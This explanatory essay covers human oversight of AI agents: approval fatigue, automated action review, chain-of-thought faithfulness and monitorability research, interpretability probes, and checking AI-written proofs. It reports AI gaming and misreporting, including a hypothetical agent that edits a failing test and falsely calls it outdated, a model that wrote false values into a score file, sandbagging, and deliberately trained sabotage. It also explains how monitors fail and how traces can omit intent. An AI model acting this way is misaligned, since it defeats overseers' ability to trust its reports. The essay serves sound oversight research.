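Users approve 97% of the permission requests they see in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Anthropic used these figures to argue for auto mode, in which a model reviews actions in place of the user, so it has a commercial interest in how people interpret them.

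A high approval rate by itself does not show that users are careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful. A careful user refuses those 30 and approves the other 97%. A user who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but on average stops only about one of the harmful ones. Telling these two users apart requires knowing which requests were harmful.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they look at plans more closely than at single commands. That may be so, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and a user may reject one just to ask for a revision. Repeated approval is also an unreliable measure of trust because it may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving, as *Let the Agent Do It?* notes.

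Anthropic also reports an experiment that measured how often people refuse a dangerous command. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use a coding agent, and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused only six of the commands that auto mode let through, so adding their refusals would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

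Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue from the session cannot explain why about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. They may have already had a habit of approving requests, or they may not have understood the command. They might also have been more careful with their own code than in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them.

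People did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions involving e-mail, purchases and the like. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of these, while an automated reviewer blocked about 54%.

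Yan's study used few approval requests and described the agent's actions in plain language. Participants needed no technical knowledge to decide whether an action fitted an everyday request. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these factors mattered most, but together they suggest that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention.

### Changing how people review

The most obvious remedy is to ask people less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to a reviewer with one that refers 500. If the reviewer is clicking "approve" out of habit by the 300th request, the system that asks more often can be less safe. The paper's results come from modelling rather than from observing reviewers. An attacker could also cause this fatigue deliberately, according to work at Google DeepMind cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global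 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

Yan tested one way of reducing approval requests with human participants. One group set rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". The rules cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but about 60% of the overreaching actions went ahead, compared with about 40% when people decided on each action separately. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, so having fewer requests did not make them more careful with the rest.

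Companies can also choose which requests people review by how much damage an action could do and how easily someone could undo it. In auto mode, Claude Code may read files and edit those within the project without review, because developers can inspect and reverse the edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a model that decides whether to block them. In an early test on 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions, this model missed 17%. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who already reviewed every action carefully, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. The test measured how well the model sorts actions, not whether people judge better when they see only the risky ones.

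Deliberate friction is meant to make reviewers think before they approve. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or to say what evidence would change their mind. The paper draws on earlier research into AI-assisted decisions, which also gives early signs that users may dislike systems that reduce their overreliance on AI. Reviewers could also answer mechanically, as Bainbridge's operators did when they filled in their logs.

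Breaks and rotation are meant to keep reviewers fresh. The half-hour limit on vigilance and the decline in Anthropic's experiment are both reasons to try them, but neither is a test of rotation. A fresh reviewer also knows less about what the agent has been doing, so frequent rotation could reduce situation awareness as well as fatigue. Time for a handover would help, as it did for the operators who arrived early. Reviewers could also spend some time doing the underlying work without AI, much as Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift.

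A company can test whether any of these changes work by slipping known harmful actions into the stream of requests and counting how many the reviewers refuse, as in Anthropic's experiment. If they catch 14 out of 100, their approval gives little assurance that an action is safe, however many requests they handle. The company can then change the number of requests or the length of a shift and measure again.

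Such tests have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure of good review can lose its value once people work to satisfy it. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. Testers can limit this loss of trust by keeping planted cases rare and telling reviewers about each one afterwards. Choosing the right flaws to plant is harder. A reviewer who refuses every planted command that would delete a database might still approve a payment change that loses refunds in a way no tester thought of.

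## Whether an agent's written reasoning shows why it acted

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often checked an agent's plan or skimmed its explanations instead of reading its code. This saves time, but it works only if the text gives the agent's real reasons for acting.

### Faithful and monitorable

A reasoning trace is *faithful* if it reports what actually produced the action. It is *monitorable* if a *monitor*, which may be a person or another model, can use it to predict or detect the behaviour of interest. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines both terms more strictly. A reasoning step is faithful if the model's internal activity encodes the step's content and that activity helps cause the output. A behaviour is monitorable by a given kind of monitor if such a monitor detects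 it in new cases more accurately than a baseline, such as always giving the most common verdict.

Suppose the payment agent changed the test because that was the quickest way to make it pass. In its trace, the agent works out which line to change, then claims that the old test was out of date. The stated reason is false, so the trace is unfaithful. But a reviewer can see from the trace that the agent changed the test and didn't fix the bug, so the trace is monitorable for that behaviour.

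Now suppose the agent stops the double charges by ignoring any second transaction with the same customer and amount within a minute, and the trace faithfully records how it arrived at this rule. Even from this trace, a reviewer who doesn't know that the company sometimes pays a customer two equal refunds in a row cannot tell that the rule will block the second one. Someone from the accounts department might notice.

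Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) care about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitorability. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, they give the example of an agent that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its trace is not completely faithful, but any monitor that knows this fact can follow it. They add that a monitor can fail either because the trace lacks the relevant information or because the monitor cannot understand it (a problem of legibility).

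### How a trace comes about and what it leaves out

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, it passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. These layers transform long lists of numbers called *activations*, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The chosen token is added to the text, and the process repeats. An agent writes its trace the same way.

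At first, people got traces by telling models to think step by step. Developers now train *reasoning models* to write them, using reinforcement learning that rewards the final result. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, explains that this training doesn't grade the trace itself, so the model gains nothing directly by making it look harmless. Overseers may therefore find intentions in the trace that the model would keep out of its answer. Models about to cheat or do damage have written "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" in their traces.

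The same training doesn't reward completeness either. The model doesn't need to write down something that can influence the answer inside its layers. For example, a comment in the payment code that calls the test outdated could make the agent more likely to change the test, without the trace mentioning the comment. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, cite an earlier finding of a similar gap in simple arithmetic, where a model's account of how it added numbers had little to do with how it actually added them.

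Overseers may not see the trace itself, because some providers release only a summary. Li and colleagues warn that summarising can remove the doubts and changes of mind that a monitor needs, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Evidence about raw traces may not apply to the summaries that an agent's customers read.

### Why hard tasks leave a written record

Some reasoning has to pass through the written trace. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, in which information moves only from earlier layers to later ones while the model computes a token. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it down and reads it back in. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps a model can take without writing anything when each step depends on the one before. If a model could take five such steps per token and a task needed 20, it would have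 to pass intermediate results through the text at least three times.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that a Transformer must use its written reasoning as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can by default understand this reasoning. Only the first conclusion follows from the Transformer's design. A model could in principle give words private meanings, but because it learned from human text, it tends to use them much as people do.

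They distinguish this *necessity* to think out loud from a *propensity* to do so. To fix the payment bug, the agent may have to follow a dropped connection through the charge, the confirmation and the retry, which could take enough steps that it needs to write them down. Changing one line of a test takes very few steps, so if the agent mentions that change in its trace, it does so out of habit, which further training could alter.

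The argument therefore applies best to harm that takes planning, such as sabotage that must get past a code reviewer. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks take this kind of planning, though they call it an open question whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning. An agent can delete the customer records with one short command, which takes little planning. Even on a hard task, the agent might write down only the harmless part of its reasoning.

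A trace can therefore be much stronger evidence against an agent than in its favor. If the payment agent writes that it will hide the lost refunds, the reviewer has a strong reason to reject the change. A trace with nothing suspicious in it is a weak reason to approve, unless someone has shown that the agent could not have planned the harm without writing about it.

### The hint experiments

Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding a cue that could change a model's answer and checking whether the trace mentions it. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the cue probably caused the switch, and the researchers count the trace as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the cue.

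The test goes back to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues. According to the forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar questions that differed in a biasing feature, which affected the answers but was never mentioned in the traces. In another 2023 study, Lanham and colleagues altered the trace instead and checked whether the answer changed. Chen and colleagues used hints to test reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) say that paper is one of several that rely heavily on hints to claim that leading models often write highly unfaithful traces.

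Li and colleagues ran a version with 398 questions on DeepSeek-14B, a model whose internal workings researchers can inspect. One question was about a passage in which Pope Urban II discusses Jerusalem. Without a cue, the model correctly answered that the passage concerned pilgrimages. When told that a Stanford professor endorsed an option about trade routes, the model chose that option. It kept its correct answer when told that the user believed the same wrong option.

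Across all questions, the model chose the professor's wrong option 112 times. In 48 of these cases it had answered correctly without the cue, so the cue plausibly changed its answer. In the other 64 it had not answered correctly without the cue, so it might have chosen that option anyway. Li and colleagues checked a smaller set of traces for mentions of the cue and found them in 73%. They point out that a mention doesn't establish faithfulness, because a trace can name the professor and still misdescribe how the name affected the answer.

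Omitting the cue may not prove unfaithfulness either. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete traces as unfaithful. A model computes in many parts of its network at once, so any step-by-step account has to leave things out. When they applied other measures of faithfulness to traces that had failed the hint test, many passed, and for some models more than half did.

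Which cause a trace omits matters more to an overseer than whether the trace counts as incomplete or unfaithful. A trace can omit how the payment agent parsed a line of code without misleading anyone. But if it omits that a stray comment led the agent to change the test, the reviewer lacks the one fact that would have prompted them to examine that change.

The test has also become harder to run. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, another forum post, quotes Anthropic's observation that Claude Opus 4 used clues in the prompt "substantially less frequently" than earlier models. If a clue doesn't affect the answer, researchers can't use it to test whether the written reasoning leaves out something that did.

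### METR's reply

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025), METR argued that traces can be useful for monitoring even if they often fail the hint test. The paper treats a trace as a scratchpad that a model uses when a task is too complex to do without one. The clues in Anthropic's earlier tests were simple enough for the models to use without writing anything, so there was little reason to expect the clues to appear in the trace.

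To test this, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. Some stated the answer, while others hid it in a calculation or a brainteaser. For each clue, the researchers measured the probability a model gave to the right answer when it had to respond without writing any reasoning. They called a clue trivial if this probability was 99% or more, and said it required a trace if it was 1% or less. They paired the clues with mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers that the model had to supply itself, which made lucky guesses unlikely. A correct answer therefore meant the model had almost certainly used the clue.

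METR examined 21,272 trajectories in which the model needed written reasoning to use the clue. In only three was it plausible that the model neither mentioned the clue nor showed how it worked the clue out.

This standard is more lenient than the one in the hint experiments. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2 and later adds 7. The model invented the dream, but its trace includes every step of the calculation. METR counts such a trace as faithful in a relaxed sense but not in a strict one, which would require the trace to acknowledge the clue. The models did not reliably meet the strict standard even on complex clues.

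METR also measured monitorability directly by having a second model, OpenAI's o3, judge whether the first model had used a clue. o3 saw the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the cases where the model had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the solutions reached without one. It caught about 99% even when using the clue required no written reasoning. When the trace didn't mention the clue, o3 could presumably often infer its use because the trace gave a correct answer to a very hard problem without any working that led to it.

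Reviewers of the payment change may not have such a gap to look for, because an agent that loses refunds can still do a lot of real work on the double charges. A false-alarm rate of 3.8% would also be hard to manage at high volumes. METR had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and that prompt may also have made them mention the clues more often. The results still held up when the researchers made modest efforts to get the models to obscure their reasoning.

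### How researchers measure monitorability now

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. They are of three kinds:

- *Intervention* tests extend the hint experiment. Researchers change something in the agent's environment and ask whether a monitor can tell from the trace why the behaviour changed.
- *Process* tests use problems with only a few possible routes to a solution, such as a proof that needs one of certain theorems. The monitor has to identify the steps the agent took.
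- *Outcome-property* tests use outputs with a property that researchers can check independently, such as whether code cheats its tests. The monitor has to predict that property from the trace or the actions.

The main score is called g-mean². As *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains, it is a simple product:

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 90% of the real cases and leaves 95% of the others unflagged scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because its specificity is zero.

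Intervention tests need an adjustment because they don't show which individual answers the cue caused. Suppose an agent gives the cued answer in 24 of 30 runs with the cue and in 6 of 30 without it. The cue raised the rate from 0.2 to 0.8, so it accounts for at least 0.6/0.8, or 75%, of those 24 answers. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) takes the share of the 24 answers that the monitor attributes to the cue, divides it by this minimum, and caps the score at 1. A monitor that attributes 60% of them to the cue therefore scores 0.6/0.75 = 0.8.

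With 30 runs that include a cue and 30 that don't, a cue that does nothing will seem to have a positive effect about half the time. Guan and colleagues found that such noise had produced an apparent fall in monitorability late in one training run, on a test of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. By then the model had mostly stopped responding to the cue, so the monitor had almost nothing to detect. The researchers now use some of the runs to check that the cue has an effect and the rest to score the monitor. With this correction, the late stages of training had too few usable cases to report a score.

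In December 2025, OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, monitors that read a model's written reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability in two of OpenAI's large training runs. But scores were very low on one test of whether a monitor could detect reasoning about how to please the user.

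Monitors also did better when researchers asked the agent a follow-up question, such as whether it had done "something sketchy". Most of the benefit came from the new trace the agent wrote before replying, rather than the reply itself. A reviewer who questions the payment agent should therefore read the trace before its reply, if the provider makes it available.

OpenAI also describes a possible trade-off in which a developer uses a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model can be easier to monitor, but it uses more computation and performs slightly worse. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a *monitorability tax*.

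These findings may not carry over to later models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When a monitor succeeds or fails for other reasons

A monitoring score, good or bad, doesn't show whether traces are faithful. Li and colleagues support this with two case studies.

In the first, models looked for security flaws in code. A jury of three OpenAI models judged each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer, yet for DeepSeek-14B it gave the right verdict only 42% of the time. Always answering "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

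According to one of those analyses, a program reserved too little memory because null characters, which mark the end of a text, could appear in the middle of one. The explanation was coherent but wrong, because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character. The jury unanimously accepted the analysis, but two human reviewers rejected it.

Li and colleagues tested whether the traces reflected the models' computation by disrupting a pattern of activations in DeepSeek-14B associated with identifying a flaw. This changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they disrupted random patterns. The difference is modest but suggests that the pattern affected the answer. Unfaithful traces therefore can't explain the jury's failure, since the jury had everything it needed to check the analyses. Stronger monitors might do better, as the researchers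 accept.

The second study used the Stanford professor as its cue. A monitor that read the trace and knew the correct answers sorted all 22 test cases into those where the cue had changed the answer and those where it had not. But a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the test did not show that reading the trace helped. Seven attempts to find a small part of the model where the cue took effect failed.

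Li and colleagues propose that researchers state which links from computation to trace to monitor they have tested and which they assume. In their example, a university wants to know whether an AI tutor gives in to claims of authority. The evidence would justify using the monitor to flag answers in which the tutor gives in on similar questions, but not showing students the trace as an account of how the tutor reached its answer.

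The payment company could test whether the trace helps reviewers by comparing those who see it with those who see only the code. If both groups catch the same number of planted flaws, the trace isn't helping, even if it is faithful.

### Why OpenAI keeps graders away from the trace

During training, an automated *grader*, often a language model, scores outputs, and those scores determine the reward. Suppose a grader read the payment agent's trace and lowered the agent's score for writing "I'll just change the test". The agent could earn a higher score by fixing the bug, or by still changing the test without writing about it. Training would reinforce either response. If it reinforced the second, the agent would behave just as badly and the company would have a less informative trace.

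Christiano described this conflict in 2016. OpenAI's answer is to read reasoning traces for signs of misbehaviour but avoid putting what Guan and colleagues call "strong optimization pressure" on them.

OpenAI accidentally gave graders access to reasoning traces during some reinforcement learning for recent models. The company investigated and presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

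Hiding the trace from graders doesn't remove all the training pressure on it. The same network writes both the trace and the answer, so training it to give pleasing answers can also change how it writes its reasoning. Developers who find cheating in the traces and then fix the training tasks may also, over several rounds of training, favour models whose traces reveal less. Korbak and colleagues list both effects among the reasons monitorability is fragile. They also warn against an unconditional ban on grading traces, because rewarding sound reasoning directly might make some models safer. A developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a large gain in safety.

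New model designs could weaken the argument that long reasoning has to pass through text. A *looped* model runs its activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token, so it can take more reasoning steps without writing them down. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at OpenAI's use of this technique. They mainly feared that other companies would copy it and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps.

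A new model design doesn't necessarily make traces less useful, though. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applied OpenAI's tests to a model that refines many tokens at once instead of writing them one by one. That model was about as monitorable as the corresponding ordinary Gemma model, even though its traces were shorter.

### Looking inside the model

A reasoning trace can omit a cause of the agent's action, but researchers can look for that cause in the model's activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) does this with a technique called the *Jacobian lens*. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the technique finds the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to say that word, immediately or later.

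The calculation measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the final layer, on average:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t stands for the activations at layer ℓ and text position t, h_final,t′ for the last layer's activations at the same or a later position, and E for the average over positions and a thousand sample prompts. Multiplying activations by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model say. Anthropic calls the space these patterns make up the *J-space*.

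The lens can list words that the model never writes. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a model completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with only "8", but the lens showed "spider" partway through the computation. When researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered "6". This showed that the unwritten word helped cause the answer, which nobody can establish by reading a trace.

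The lens can also provide evidence of intent. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. As it wrote the false values, the lens showed "manipulation" active in its J-space. A reviewer could have found the edit in the trajectory, but the lens reading is evidence that it was not an innocent mistake.

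In another case, Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a model in a way that led it to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary coding requests, the words "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" were active inside the model before it wrote anything, even when its output looked unremarkable. The unmodified model showed no such activity. This warning is closer to what an overseer needs because the visible text gave none. But the researchers already knew this model was misaligned, and an overseer who suspected nothing would have to recognise the warning among many harmless readings.

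Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient. Well-practised behaviour can bypass it. For example, a model can keep writing fluent Spanish after researchers replace "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. An agent that had learned to change failing tests routinely might do so without activating any revealing word. The researchers can't make sense of some readings, and they can't yet predict which tasks will use the J-space. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which a company that rents its agent from a developer usually doesn't have.

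The lens also doesn't show how the words on its list relate to each other. If "refund", "lose" and "test" were all active while the payment agent wrote its change, the agent might be planning to lose refunds without failing the test, or writing a test to make sure none get lost.

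## Whether people can follow a correct explanation

Even if the payment agent explains its 400-line change truthfully and completely, the reviewer may be unable to tell from the explanation whether to approve the change. The explanation also has to be *legible*, meaning that its intended reader can follow and check it in the time available. Legibility therefore depends on the reader and the deadline as well as the text. The engineer who built the refund system might need ten minutes to check an explanation that would take a new colleague a week.

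### What gets in the reader's way

Length is the most obvious obstacle. A full account of the agent's work may take more time to read than the reviewer has. A reviewer who does finish it has to remember an assumption from page 3 when it matters on page 90.

The explanation may also use unfamiliar concepts. For example, the agent may have fixed the bug by sorting transactions into a kind of group that no engineer has used before. Even if every sentence about these groups is short and true, the reviewer has to learn to think in terms of them before she can spot a mistake.

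Sometimes the reader lacks background knowledge that the explanation doesn't contain, like the reviewer who didn't know that the company sometimes pays two equal refunds in a row.

A summary shortens a long explanation, but someone has to choose what to leave out. If the agent's summary covers the dropped connections and the retries but omits the one line that affects refunds, the reviewer won't learn that refunds are affected, even though everything in the summary is true.

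These obstacles need different remedies. More time helps with length but not with missing background. For that, the company needs a reader from the accounts department. New concepts need definitions and worked examples, which make the explanation longer. A reviewer can make up for a bad summary by going back to the full text, but then has to read all of it.

Mathematics is a good test of legibility because faithfulness hardly matters there. A proof is correct if each step follows from earlier ones, regardless of how its author found it. If mathematicians can't learn from a correct proof, it must be because they have trouble following it.

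### Proofs that nobody can survey

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They showed that the smallest map needing a fifth colour, if there were one, would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. They then used about 1,200 hours of computer time to show that no such map could contain any of them.

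The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that proofs had until then been *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician could go through the whole proof and confirm it. Nobody could do this for the computer's part of the four-color proof. Mathematicians accepted that part because a machine running a certain program had produced a certain output, and Tymoczko regarded this as the report of an experiment. He concluded that people knew the theorem partly through empirical evidence, and that accepting it as proved changed what counts as a proof.

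Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, a brilliant imaginary Martian mathematician. At first Simon publishes proofs that other Martians can check. Later he announces results that are too hard for them to follow, and they accept these on his word. Tymoczko thought that relying on the computer had the same form as relying on Simon, but that the reasons for trusting each were not equally good.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need surveyability to recognise a proof, but that it isn't part of what makes an argument a proof. In his view the computer merely extended mathematicians' means of checking. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in the same year that long calculations had always required trust in whoever did the sums, so the proof of the four-colour theorem introduced nothing new.

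Both replies are persuasive when people designed the procedure that the machine carries out. Appel and Haken knew what their program tested and why the result mattered, but Simon's Martians know nothing comparable. A mathematician who receives a proof from a very capable AI is in much the same position as the Martians, unless there is an independent way to check it.

Georges Gonthier provided an independent check of the four-colour theorem in 2005. He rewrote the proof in a formal language so that a general-purpose program called Coq could check every step, including the computations.

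### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Lean is a more recent language of the same kind. An author writes the definitions, theorem and proof in Lean, and a program accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results found by a version of its Astra model, all with proofs in Lean. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the written arguments with the model's help.

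A far larger and less thoroughly checked release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof.

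The claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was one of those that had a Lean version. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is intractable to improve even slightly on the approximations that current methods give. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has worked on the conjecture for many years, tried to read the manuscript the night it was released. *The Mathocalypse*, by her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), quotes her as calling it "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help".

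Her complaints cover most of the obstacles above. The proof depended on a completely new code, built by a recursive construction she called bizarre. It used earlier work with no explanation of why known impossibility results didn't rule out that use. She asked Astra what one component was supposed to guarantee, and it assembled the answer from claims scattered throughout the paper. The Lean proof was a strong reason to believe the conjecture, but it didn't give her a readable account of why it is true.

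Other readers found the quality uneven. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, thought the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

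The first refutation came within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen more. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction used in the other two. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts with detecting the error. Lean would have rejected a formal proof that contained the faulty step.

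Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but some to contain possibly serious errors. He worries mainly about the proofs that Lean hasn't checked, which make up more than half of the total. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Publishing them could help readers decide how much to trust a manuscript they can't check, because a model that reports when it can't find a proof deserves more trust than one that writes a plausible proof anyway.

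A manuscript takes longer to confirm than to refute, because one wrong sign can be enough to refute it, while confirming it without Lean means reading all of it. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. He expects mathematicians to take time to accept the results. On 7 October, Aaronson thought that nobody had yet understood more than a few of the proofs, if any. Outsiders have published more detailed assessments of two proofs that OpenAI announced separately, one about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids and one about the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics.

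### What a formal proof leaves people to check

People can accept a Lean proof without reading every step or trusting its author. But someone still has to check that the formal theorem, including the definitions it uses, means what mathematicians intended. For example, a theorem about "Yang–Mills theory" is only about that theory if the formal definition of it is correct.

OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof has 1,147 pages of prose and around a million lines of Lean. The company announced it on 26 October and left a committee of five physicists to assess it. On 10 November the committee accepted that the theory exists in the mathematicians' sense, but wrote of the prose version that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. The physicists had checked whether the formal version corresponded to the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

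That check found a fault. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. Lean could not have found this fault, because the weaker theorem was also true.

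Software can help people review formal statements. *Formal Conjectures*, a library of unsolved problems written in Lean, relies on careful human review to catch wrong statements. Its maintainers also plan to run AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system, on the library's statements from time to time. An easy proof of a famously hard conjecture would suggest that its Lean statement is wrong.

A separate difficulty arises for people who want to learn from the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate it with a polynomial:

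p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

A user asked a chatbot to put into Lean a supposed proof that p(x) is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. The chatbot found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and used it to write a Lean proof. Lean accepted that proof, so the theorem is true, but the user's argument is still wrong.

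Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the written proof bounds the first *m* derivatives of a solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the written proof and the code have different bounds, derived by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean code gives no assurance that the written proof is right, but they do not claim that the proof is wrong.

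Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models produced two distinct proofs. Having two proofs would matter little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who borrows the lemma from the paper may be relying on an argument that no person or program has fully checked.

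Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can faithfully translate every mathematical text into Lean, because resolving the ambiguities is in general harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary computer program ever stops). People can still compare a particular paper with its Lean version, but for 1,147 pages that would require much of the reading that Lean was supposed to save.

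### Why the payment company gets less from formal proof

The payment company could ask its agent for a formal proof along with the code. Engineers have produced such proofs for a compiler and for the core of an operating system. The company would first have to decide what the agent should prove.

A company could require that the system never charge an order twice, but software that never charges anyone meets that requirement. The company could add that the system must charge every valid order once. The agent's rule against repeated transactions might meet both requirements and still block the second of two equal refunds. To prevent that, someone has to write a requirement about refunds, and they will think of it only if they know that such refunds occur.

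Mathematicians had agreed on how to state the Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills problems long before OpenAI's model worked on them, but specialists were still needed to write a correct formal version of one of them. Nobody at the payment company has a complete list of what its software should do. Such a list might be longer than the code, and then checking it would be no easier than reviewing the change.

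A proof about software also depends on assumptions about the outside world, such as how the bank's server responds when a connection drops. If the bank changes its server, the proof remains valid but may no longer describe the system. A program can also meet every stated requirement and still do harm, for example by copying customer records to an outside server, whereas a strange step in a mathematical proof is harmless if it is valid.

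Formal proof could still save the company some work. If the reviewer knows for certain that the double charges will stop, she can spend her hour on the refunds and the customer records.

### Training models to write checkable answers

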